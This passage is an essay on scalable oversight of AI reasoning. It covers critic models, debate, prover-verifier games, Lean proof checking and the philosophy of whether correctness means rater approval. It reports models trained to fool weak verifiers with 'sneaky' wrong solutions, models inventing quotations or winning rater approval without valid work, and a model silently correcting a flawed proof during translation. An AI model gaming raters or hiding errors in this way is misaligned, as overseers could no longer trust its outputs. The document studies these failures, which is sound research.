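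McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and a critic model learned from people's ratings of its reviews. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked flawless.

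A rater who trusts the critic too much adds nothing to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check models' answers with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too heavily when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. For step labels, this suggests that a critic should point to the doubtful inference and leave the verdict to the rater.

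More recent systems put a second model between the critic and the human. OSVerify, a proof checker from a group that includes Liu, uses one agent to propose errors and another to test whether they are real. Liu describes a number-theory manuscript in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one, although it ran on an older model. The tool's own developers selected this case, so it doesn't show how often OSVerify beats the alternatives, but it does show that strong models can miss an error even after repeated review.

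Critics also raise false alarms. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 cases in which an AI judge had flagged a model's proof as wrong. They confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and objected that it left out a case that the statement didn't require. The experts could settle each dispute by reading one specific complaint, which is much less work than reading every proof in search of an unknown flaw. But this part of their review covered only flagged proofs, so it could not reveal errors that the judge had missed.

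### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than to attack, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Only the debaters could read the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without arguments.

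Debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked the quotations that occurred in it. This removed the simplest trick that Wen and colleagues' trained models had used, inventing quotations. Debaters could still select real sentences misleadingly, but their opponents could respond by quoting the sentences left out.

The results are less encouraging when judges and debaters have the same information. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported a null result in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed on tasks without hidden information. Khan and colleagues' large gain may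 therefore come mainly from debaters passing on facts. A rater of a written proof has a different problem, because they can already see every line but lack the skill or time to assess them.

Debate has since helped human judges assess disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges who read a debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, so debate reduced the influence of prior beliefs without removing it. None of these experiments involved long proofs.

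### Training for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can train the policy to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of helping the rater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to grade-school problems were correct. A larger model then learned to play two roles, a helpful one rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a sneaky one rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

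People with limited time then judged solutions from different stages of training. The later the stage, the more accurately they judged the helpful solutions and the less accurately they judged the sneaky ones. So both the helpful model's clarity to a weak verifier and the sneaky model's ability to fool one carried over to human readers. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for right answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax.

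The verifier learned from answer keys, so the method is limited to problems that have them. Shao and colleagues' later proof-writing system avoids that limit, but its verifier learned from experts' scores, so it relies on expert approval again.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Critiques and debates rely on someone pointing out the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), described a case where that is impossible. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion false, for example because a different method gives another result. But the judge has time to examine only one step, and the honest debater has to guess which one to pick, so there is a 99% chance that the judge will find that step sound and side with the opponent.

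The judge can't solve this problem by rejecting every argument that is too long to check, because a valid argument of 100 steps would lead to the same debate, with one side insisting that there must be an error somewhere but failing to produce it. A policy trained to win such debates only has to write arguments whose flaws take a lot of work to find, even if it doesn't understand where they go wrong.

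Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. They proved that honest debaters can win without much more computation than their opponents if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

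That requirement suits a claim supported by several independent kinds of evidence, but it suits a long proof poorly because every step has to hold. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. The remedy is to have a computer check every step, which people can't do.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. It would reject a derivation of 5x = 6x + 14 from 5x = 2(3x − 7), however confident the comments in the code sounded. The kernel meets both parts of the definition of tracking almost perfectly, and it checks long proofs as reliably as short ones.

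This is how people could accept Alpöge's proof without reading it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the people who maintain Lean's mathematical library describe four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, and the derivation passed several independently written checkers. Only the first check depends on human judgement of mathematical content, and it concerns one short definition. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require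 publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The formal statement can easily go wrong. Suppose someone translates the fraction problem into Lean and declares x to be a natural number, a whole number from 0 up. Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 2/5 equals 0. If x is 4, the denominator 3x − 7 is 5, and 4/5 is also 0. Lean would therefore confirm that 4 solves x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and reject any proof that x must be 14. Every derivation it accepted would be valid, but only for the mistranslated problem.

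Experts miss such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed each translation for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and departures from the paper. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and the team confirmed and fixed these mistakes. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 such corrections. An error rate of 22% after careful review is high, especially since reviewing a statement is a far smaller task than reviewing a proof.

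A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate it into Lean, the model used the right factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. A developer who rewarded written proofs whenever their Lean translations compiled would give this incorrect proof full reward.

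The same paper reports mismatches in a real case, OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One written lemma bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker by a slightly different argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. On that view the theorem is proved, but a person still needs to check the written lemma.

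Another drawback of formal proofs as a source of reward is that a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero as nonsense, so a policy learns nothing from near misses. Developers could train a reward model to give partial credit, and *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing models might do this. It paired 250 correct Lean proofs with incorrect versions. Some of the incorrect versions had one small change, some included comments justifying the flawed reasoning, and some were long and looked impressive. In one test, a model scored each proof separately and had to give the correct one the higher score. In the other, it compared the two proofs and had to pick the correct one whichever order they appeared in.

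| Model | Separate scores | Direct comparison, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B, trained as a judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Gödel-V2-32B, trained to write Lean proofs | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, trained to write Lean proofs | 13.7% | 9.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

Equal scores counted as failures, which probably explains why so many models did worse than guessing in the first test. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the errors, so its lead may not carry over to errors from other sources. Newer models may also do much better. Even so, models trained to write Lean proofs were poor at recognising them. Adding a learned reward for partial progress brings back the fallible judgement that Lean had removed, so a developer who does this would need to let the kernel's result override that reward on finished proofs.

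### Research mathematics

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are a hard test for expert approval because most of them are new, difficult and long. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, published the results it judged significant, and warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which leaves readers to check the rest.

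OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI's internal audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how often it produces convincing but invalid proofs.

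Liu reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in each of 11 of these preprints. The sample is small and comes from the tool's makers. If it is at all typical, many of the manuscripts contain steps that a careful rater should mark negative. Sutherland expects most such mistakes to be fixable, in which case the theorem may be true even though the written proof has an invalid step. The same manuscript would then be scored positively if the reward were for the theorem and negatively if it were for the steps.

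Much of the material has had no expert reading. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Rejecting a proof because it is unreadable is a reasonable way to abstain, but it doesn't show whether the proof is valid.

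An earlier, smaller release has held up better. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. All ten had Lean certificates, so the audit provides little evidence about proofs without them. One objection to an apparent error was mistaken because software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF.

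Human mathematics is the fair comparison, and its published proofs sometimes contain errors. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, re-examined a proof that relied on a computer calculation and that referees had approved in 2025, and found 11 defects that affected the argument. The theorem may well be true, but the published calculation doesn't prove it.

Experts also have to decide what a correct formal proof has achieved, and their work on formal proofs now goes into comparing the code with the claims in words. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The critical blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the released Lean proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes without further properties. No proof-checking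 kernel could settle this objection, because it concerns the choice of theorem. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the physicists' published assessments of this part as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in words.

### Law, medicine and philosophy

Most reasoning can't be checked by a proof assistant's kernel. Legal systems rely instead on opponents with a motive to find mistakes, and on higher courts that can review a judge's written reasons. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side couldn't find the cases, and the court imposed a $5,000 fine. A rater can also check a citation by looking up the case. But competent judges disagree about whether a real precedent applies to new facts, so a rater's label on that question records one person's view.

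Researchers can test medical conclusions against patient outcomes. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. They reasoned that because these heartbeats predicted death, suppressing them should save lives. Expert raters at the time would probably have marked this argument correct, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. Trials take years and test only the conclusion, so developers use expert opinion for routine scoring. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for good answers to 5,000 health conversations, but an answer can meet these criteria and still rest on poor reasoning.

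Philosophers can often put an argument into a form where anyone trained in logic can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. They can then focus on disputing the premises, which they test mainly by looking for counterexamples. Many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published cases of justified true belief that didn't seem to be knowledge. A developer who paid philosophers to label the steps in such arguments could probably get consistent labels for validity, but much less consistent labels for whether the premises are true.

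## Whether correct could mean approved

Someone who labels the steps of an argument normally assumes that there is something to get right. A label can be wrong because the step was valid or invalid before anyone read it. One might doubt this about a model whose training depends on labels. The doubt amounts to an argument:

1. Training rewards only acceptance.
2. What the model learns to produce is fixed by what training rewards.
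3. So for such a model, "correct" means "accepted".

If "correct" meant "approved", there could be no false positives, because any answer that raters approved would be correct. After training, the programs written by Wen and colleagues' model won more approval, but hardly any more of them passed the full set of tests. Under this definition, the model would still have become better at programming.

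### From reward to meaning

Hardly any model learns from raters' acceptance alone. Before any rating begins, a language model has learned to predict a large body of human writing, in which people constantly distinguish between what is correct and what somebody accepted. For problems with known answers, developers mostly reward a correct final answer. When training does rely on ratings, the reward is usually a reward model's prediction of what raters would accept. If the reward determined what "correct" means, the word would then mean "scored highly by this reward model", and a bug that gave blank lines a high score would make them correct.

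Rewards also don't fully determine what a model learns. Suppose raters catch every error in 1,000 solutions to school problems. A model that had learned to write valid steps would earn the same reward as one that had learned to write steps raters accept. The two would behave differently only on new problems where raters make mistakes. Kessinger, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that perfect approval in training doesn't determine what a system does when circumstances change.

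A forum comment isn't evidence of how often this happens, but there is a related case in Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model, whose outputs agreed more with raters' step labels than with the labels it was trained on. The premise is more plausible for problems on which raters often err during training, because the model is then rewarded for what raters accept rather than what is valid, wherever the two differ.

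Even if a model writes exactly the steps that raters accept, it doesn't follow that "correct" means "accepted". Similarly, a forger may paint exactly the pictures that experts accept as Vermeers, but "a genuine Vermeer" doesn't mean "a picture that experts accept as a Vermeer".

The meaning of a word depends on how people use it, including when they take back a claim. Suppose every rater has approved the line 17 × 24 = 418, and somebody then points out that the product is 408. If the model replies that the line was approved but is incorrect, it is using "approved" and "correct" differently. Raters would probably approve of this reply, because they use the words differently too. Training on approval can therefore reward a model for distinguishing correctness from approval.

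If training rewards only acceptance, it does follow, as a weaker conclusion, that a model gets no reward for being right where raters are wrong. This is a serious practical problem with using approval to measure correctness. It could not arise if "correct" meant "approved", because raters could not then be wrong about what is correct.

### Measure or definition

From 1889 to 1960, a metre was by definition the distance between two lines on a metal bar in a vault near Paris. A tape measure could be wrong about the length of a metre, but the bar could not. Developers can use raters' approval in either way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

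- **Extension:** Raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. The developer can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence:** Raters provide evidence about something else, such as a fact or the views of a community. A developer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider.
- **Authority:** Raters' decisions give the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, for example a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

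Under the authority model, raters can settle a question without claiming to have found the right answer. Coyne thinks this suits some questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Coyne recommends the evidence model for questions of factual accuracy, such as whether a dose of medication is correct. Whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the line above is much more like the question about the dose.

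Developers' methods don't always make the raters' role clear. OpenAI screened its step-labelling raters by their agreement with the researchers. Coyne treats similar screening in an earlier OpenAI project as a sign of the extension model, and quotes the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". But a developer may prefer raters to track an independent standard. Coyne allows for this, and says the developer should then choose raters for their ability to do so.

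One way to tell whether researchers treat labels as evidence of correctness or as its definition is to see how they respond when a rater shows that the researchers' own label is wrong. If they correct the label because the algebra contradicts it, they were using labels as evidence. Uesato and colleagues did something similar when they judged a solution correct even though a rater had objected to a blank line in it.

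### The Euthyphro question

Even if raters accepted every valid step and rejected every invalid one, this would not show that approval defines correctness. Similarly, in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that Socrates thinks the gods love an action because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because they love it.

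The same question arises for steps. Do raters accept 5x = 6x − 14 because it follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7), or does it follow because they accept it? The reasons raters give support the first answer. A rater who defends labelling the step correct will point out that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, and would not normally cite the label itself.

If accepting the step made it valid, a rater would have nothing to check. They could learn whether it was valid only by predicting their own decision, and either decision would be correct because they had made it. Money works roughly like this. A banknote is money because people accept it, and if everyone stopped accepting it, it would no longer be money, without anyone having made a mistake about it.

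### Correctness and colour

Colours provide a better model for defining correctness by approval. People can be wrong about an object's colour in bad light, yet what counts as red seems to depend on how things look to people. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts of this kind. His later account of red amounts to this:

x is red if and only if x is disposed to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions.

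The corresponding definition for reasoning is:

A step is correct if and only if suitable raters would accept it under suitable conditions.

This is more plausible than "correct means accepted", because it allows a tired or careless rater to be wrong. But philosophers disagree about what such a definition implies. Johnston holds that redness is the disposition to look red, so a step's correctness would be its disposition to be accepted. Philip Pettit holds that "red" refers to whatever property causes red sensations in normal observers under normal conditions, which might be a physical feature of surfaces. Similarly, "correct" might refer to whatever property leads suitable raters to accept a step, and that property could be validity. Raters' responses would then help to explain how the word got its meaning, but not what makes a step valid.

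The philosopher Crispin Wright asks whether people's best judgements determine the facts or only track them. He first changes the order of the definition:

If suitable conditions obtain, then x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red.

The change deals with cases such as a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour properly requires light, but in the light it turns green. Johnston's version implies that the chameleon was not red in the dark, whereas Wright's applies only when the light is on. *The chameleon's revenge* (2011) argues that slightly different counterexamples remain.

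For judgements to determine the facts, Wright requires the statement to meet four conditions:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the statement is true by reflection alone.
- The suitable conditions are more specific than "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- The conditions don't presuppose the facts that the judgements are supposed to determine.
- Nothing else explains the match between judgements and facts.

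Wright argues that colour meets all four. Suitable conditions for judging colour include an attentive observer with normal eyesight and the light of a cloudy summer's day at noon. Shape does not meet all four, because measurement overrides appearance. A tile that looks square from every angle is not square if a ruler shows that its sides are unequal. People learn from experience, not by thinking about the concept "square", that careful looking usually agrees with measurement.

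Reasoning steps are like shapes in this respect. Multiplying out a bracket overrides the impression that a line of algebra looks right, just as measuring with a ruler overrides a judgement made by eye. Nobody could know by reflection alone whether students given ten minutes would accept all the correct programs and no others. Wen and colleagues tested this and found that the students misjudged some programs.

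A checker that never erred could still fail Wright's last condition. Lean's kernel accepts almost exactly the derivations that follow from the axioms because programmers built it to apply the rules of logic. Its acceptance doesn't make the derivations valid. Similarly, the encyclopedia article *Response-Dependence Theories* notes that neither main theory of response-dependence explains the match by supposing that people's impressions are never wrong.

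The comparison with shape has a weakness, because working out a line is also something people do, and they can do it badly. A defender of the definition could require raters to work out every line before their acceptance counts. Whether this helps depends on how much the definition can include under "suitable".

### Which raters and which conditions

If the definition specifies actual conditions, such as these students with ten minutes per program, counterexamples are easy to find. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one program passed all of its rater's own tests but failed most of the benchmark's tests.

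Stricter conditions make counterexamples rarer but don't rule them out. Expert referees approved the computer-assisted proof in which Zheng later found 11 defects. Raters would also fail to accept some valid proofs because they could not finish reading them in the time allowed. Nobody could check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand in a year, but that doesn't make its steps invalid.

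Alternatively, the definition might require whatever conditions it takes for raters to get the answer right. It would have no counterexamples, but it would be empty. One could equally say that a rock is a billion years old if and only if people who date rocks correctly would say so, but that doesn't make the rock's age depend on anyone's opinion. A developer also couldn't use the definition to decide which raters to hire or how long to give them.

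Between these extremes, the definition could require attentive raters who know the field, work out every line and have unlimited time. This is specific enough to be useful, and such raters would be right far more often than ordinary ones. But a developer would choose these conditions because they help people see whether a step is valid. If raters made more mistakes after twelve hours without a break, the developer would add a limit on working hours. Since the conditions are revised to fit validity, validity can't depend on them.

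### Acceptance in the long run

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offered a way to avoid choosing a particular group or time limit. In 1901 he described truth as agreement with the "ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Peirce had earlier written of fate and unanimous agreement but came to put more weight on scientific investigation and general consensus. *Truth and Reality*, an essay on Hilary Putnam's reading of Peirce, describes a version in which the investigators might include extraterrestrials and robots as well as humans.

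On Peirce's view, everyone can be wrong about a reasoning step for a long time. Even if all of today's raters accept 17 × 24 = 418, the step is incorrect because further investigation would lead people to reject it.

Logicians have proved something close to this match for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that every valid inference in it has a finite derivation, so trying derivations one after another would eventually confirm any valid inference. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide for every inference whether it is valid, so the same search might never rule out some invalid ones.

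Gödel's proof starts with validity and shows that a derivation must exist. This fits Socrates' order, in which people would eventually accept the step because it is valid. Likewise, investigators would converge on 408 because that is the product of the multiplication, and it is hard to see what else would explain this.

Wright's notion of *superassertibility* doesn't require an end to inquiry. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, gives a rough definition, which can be written as follows:

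P is superassertible if and only if some available state of information warrants P, and every achievable enlargement of it also warrants P.

A rater who reads a line carefully and finds no error may have a warrant for it, meaning good reason to accept it. The line is superassertible only if that warrant would survive any number of competent checks, as it would for 17 × 24 = 408. A warrant for 17 × 24 = 418 disappears once someone multiplies the numbers again, so that line was never superassertible.

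Wright also distinguishes truth from ordinary warrant. Kölbel's *Wright's Argument from Neutrality* presents the conclusion as the claim that the two coincide in normative force but may differ in extension. Coinciding in normative force means that someone who tries to assert only what is true will do the same as someone who tries to assert only what is warranted. It therefore makes little practical difference whether instructions ask raters to accept valid steps or steps they have good reason to think valid, though the labels can still be wrong in either case.

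A statement and its negation can both be unwarranted, because someone may have no evidence either way. But if a statement is not true, its negation must be, at least in ordinary mathematics. A rater who cannot follow a proof has no warrant for saying that its conclusion follows from the premises, or for saying that it doesn't.

Edwards objects to superassertibility on the grounds that many tests are not certain to give the right result even under ideal conditions. For example, if each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 reviews is 63%. Later reviewers could dismiss a false alarm, but a superassertible statement must stay warranted under every addition of information, including any after which the mistaken objection seems convincing. Smith, in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, argues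 that Wright's attempted proof that a statement is superassertible if and only if it holds relies on a premise he has not properly justified.

The standard of warrant also matters. Wright (1994), in *Realism Pure and Simple*, contrasts statements that only have to fit a fiction or legend with statements that have to represent a real city. A claim about an invented city's streets could survive endless scrutiny because it fits the story. Labelling instructions can have the same effect. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, raters could keep accepting the invalid step "2 × 7 = 14, so x = 14" indefinitely, and their acceptance would show only that the step satisfies the rule.

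Even if these difficulties have solutions, the theories don't support the conclusion that "correct" means accepted by the raters who supply the reward. Peirce and Wright allow for widespread error by appealing to investigations that no developer can carry out, so on either theory a rater's mark is still fallible evidence of correctness.

### Four test cases

The definitions give different results when raters make or correct mistakes, follow different conventions, or change their standards. In the table, the long-run definition counts a step as correct if it would still be accepted after all further competent checking.

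| Case | Actual raters' acceptance | Long-run acceptance | What the line claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater misses that 17 × 24 is not 418 | Correct | Incorrect | False |
| Raters accept the line, then see the slip | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect | False |
| One group accepts −3² = −9 and another rejects it | Correct for one group only | Correct once the convention is stated | True on one reading, false on the other |
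| Raters get used to an unchecked condition that the proof needs | Incorrect, then correct | Incorrect | Invalid as written |

Raters who change their minds provide some of the best evidence against defining correctness as their approval. A rater who approves a multiplication on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday would say that they had made a mistake on Monday, not that the multiplication was correct until they rejected it. This correction makes sense only if the first label already conflicted with something other than the rater's approval.

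The disagreement over −3² is different because both groups can do the arithmetic. Ordinary algebra treats the expression as −(3 × 3), which is −9, while the spreadsheet program Excel evaluates it as (−3) × (−3), which is 9. Shared practice determines which calculation the symbols stand for, and once the groups write the brackets, they agree on both results. Philosophers dispute whether following a rule for such symbols is only a matter of shared practice, but until the groups agree on what the expression means, one group's label doesn't refute the other's.

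Shifting standards would be especially troublesome for a developer. Suppose that at the start of a project, raters reject 80% of proofs that leave a certain condition unchecked, but after reading thousands of similar proofs by the model, they reject only 20%. If correct meant accepted by raters, the model would count as having improved even if its proofs had not changed. The raters may instead have stopped noticing the omission. The developer could check by continuing to give them the same kinds of test problem with known errors, much as OpenAI did in each round of its project.

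Some changes in standards are legitimate. A proof that was once too brief for its readers may become clear enough after they have seen the argument many times and no longer need every detail. This changes whether the explanation suits its readers, which their responses do partly determine.

### Where approval does help to make a step correct

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers adopted the method for tasks where a reward is hard to design, and that it tries to model human preferences. Sometimes a preference may have no further standard to match. A commenter in the forum discussion *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* distinguishes cases where a person can easily see which answer is right from cases where several outcomes are valid and choosing one helps to make it right. If a student asks for a proof that could be written in two equally good styles,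 the student's choice settles which one to use.

Whether a line is "clear enough for this reader" also depends partly on the reader's response. Two raters may disagree about whether a line needs more explanation because one has studied algebra for longer, and both may be right about what is clear to them. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, discusses a similar disagreement about taste, in which Tim finds stewed rhubarb delicious, Paul does not, and neither seems to be mistaken.

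Even so, a rater's approval doesn't always mean that a line is clear. A reader may feel that a line is clear but be unable to explain it. Testing can also change the result, as it did with the chameleon. A rater who studies a line for ten minutes may come to find it obvious even if it was unclear at first.

Under OpenAI's instructions, an attempt can be "reasonable" even if it leads in the wrong direction. The shared standards of experienced problem-solvers help determine what "reasonable" means, though they can differ over which attempts are worth making. But if an attempt relies on a false theorem, their approval doesn't make the theorem true.

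OpenAI's step labels combine reasonableness and clarity with truth and validity. Coyne warns that when instructions leave raters' role unclear, some will try to match the developer's preferences while others apply an independent standard or their own. To address this, Coyne proposes asking raters about separate qualities and treating each one differently. The table applies this idea to reasoning steps.

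| Question for raters | What approval contributes | Suitable raters | How to use several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the step follow? | Evidence of validity | People who know the field | Look for the error when raters disagree |
| Is it clear enough for a first-year student? | Partly makes it so | A sample of first-year students | Record the share who can follow and explain it |
| Was it reasonable to try? | Helps to set the standard | Experienced problem-solvers | Keep the range of opinion, or apply a stated policy |

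With separate labels for validity and clarity, a rater could mark a valid but laborious step as "follows" but "not clear enough", instead of giving it OpenAI's single negative label. If the rater used the single label and a proof checker later confirmed the inference, the developer could not tell whether the rater had misjudged the step's validity or correctly reported that it was hard to follow.

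## Whether validity itself rests on shared judgement

Raters who accept 17 × 24 = 418 are wrong, because the product is 408. But anyone who corrects them relies on a multiplication that somebody has done and other people have accepted. One might conclude that validity is simply what competent people agree on. Raters' approval would then lack nothing that logic has, except perhaps enough votes. The reasoning behind this view is roughly:

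1. Whether a step is valid depends on what its words and symbols mean.
2. What they mean depends on how a community agrees to use them.
3. So whether a step is valid depends on whether the community agrees that it is.

Few people would dispute that validity depends on meaning. If "×" stood for addition, 17 × 24 = 408 would be false. The best-known argument that meaning depends on agreement comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein.

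### Plus and quus

In section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a paradox. A rule seems unable to determine what anyone should do, because people can interpret any action as following it. Kripke illustrated this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an example from arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" they have always meant a different function, quus, written here as ⊕:

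x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

| Question | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The person's earlier answers fit both plus and quus. If they meant quus all along, they should now answer 5. Kripke calls this suggestion wild, but asks what fact about the person rules it out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, such a fact has to make it true that the person meant plus and show why they ought to answer 125.

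One candidate is an instruction the person has in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too. Another candidate is the person's disposition to answer 125. But nobody lives long enough to add very large numbers, so a person's dispositions also fit a function that gives 5 for every sum too large for them to attempt. Dispositions also include mistakes, so someone disposed to say that 6 + 5 = 10 and 6 + 6 = 11 would count as correctly calculating some other function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) notes that the sceptic allows the person perfect memory and faultless reasoning, so the difficulty isn't that the fact is hard to discover.

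Rules of inference are open to the same doubt. A reader who has always inferred "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" might have been following a rule with an exception for sentences of more than 1,000 words. If the reader has never met such a sentence, their past inferences fit the rule with or without the exception.

### What a community adds

In Kripke's solution, there is no such fact about the person, but other people can still be entitled to say that someone means plus. They can say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they lose that entitlement if his answers become bizarre. The practice is useful because it lets people rely on each other. For example, a customer who asks a grocer for five apples needs the grocer to use "five" the same way.

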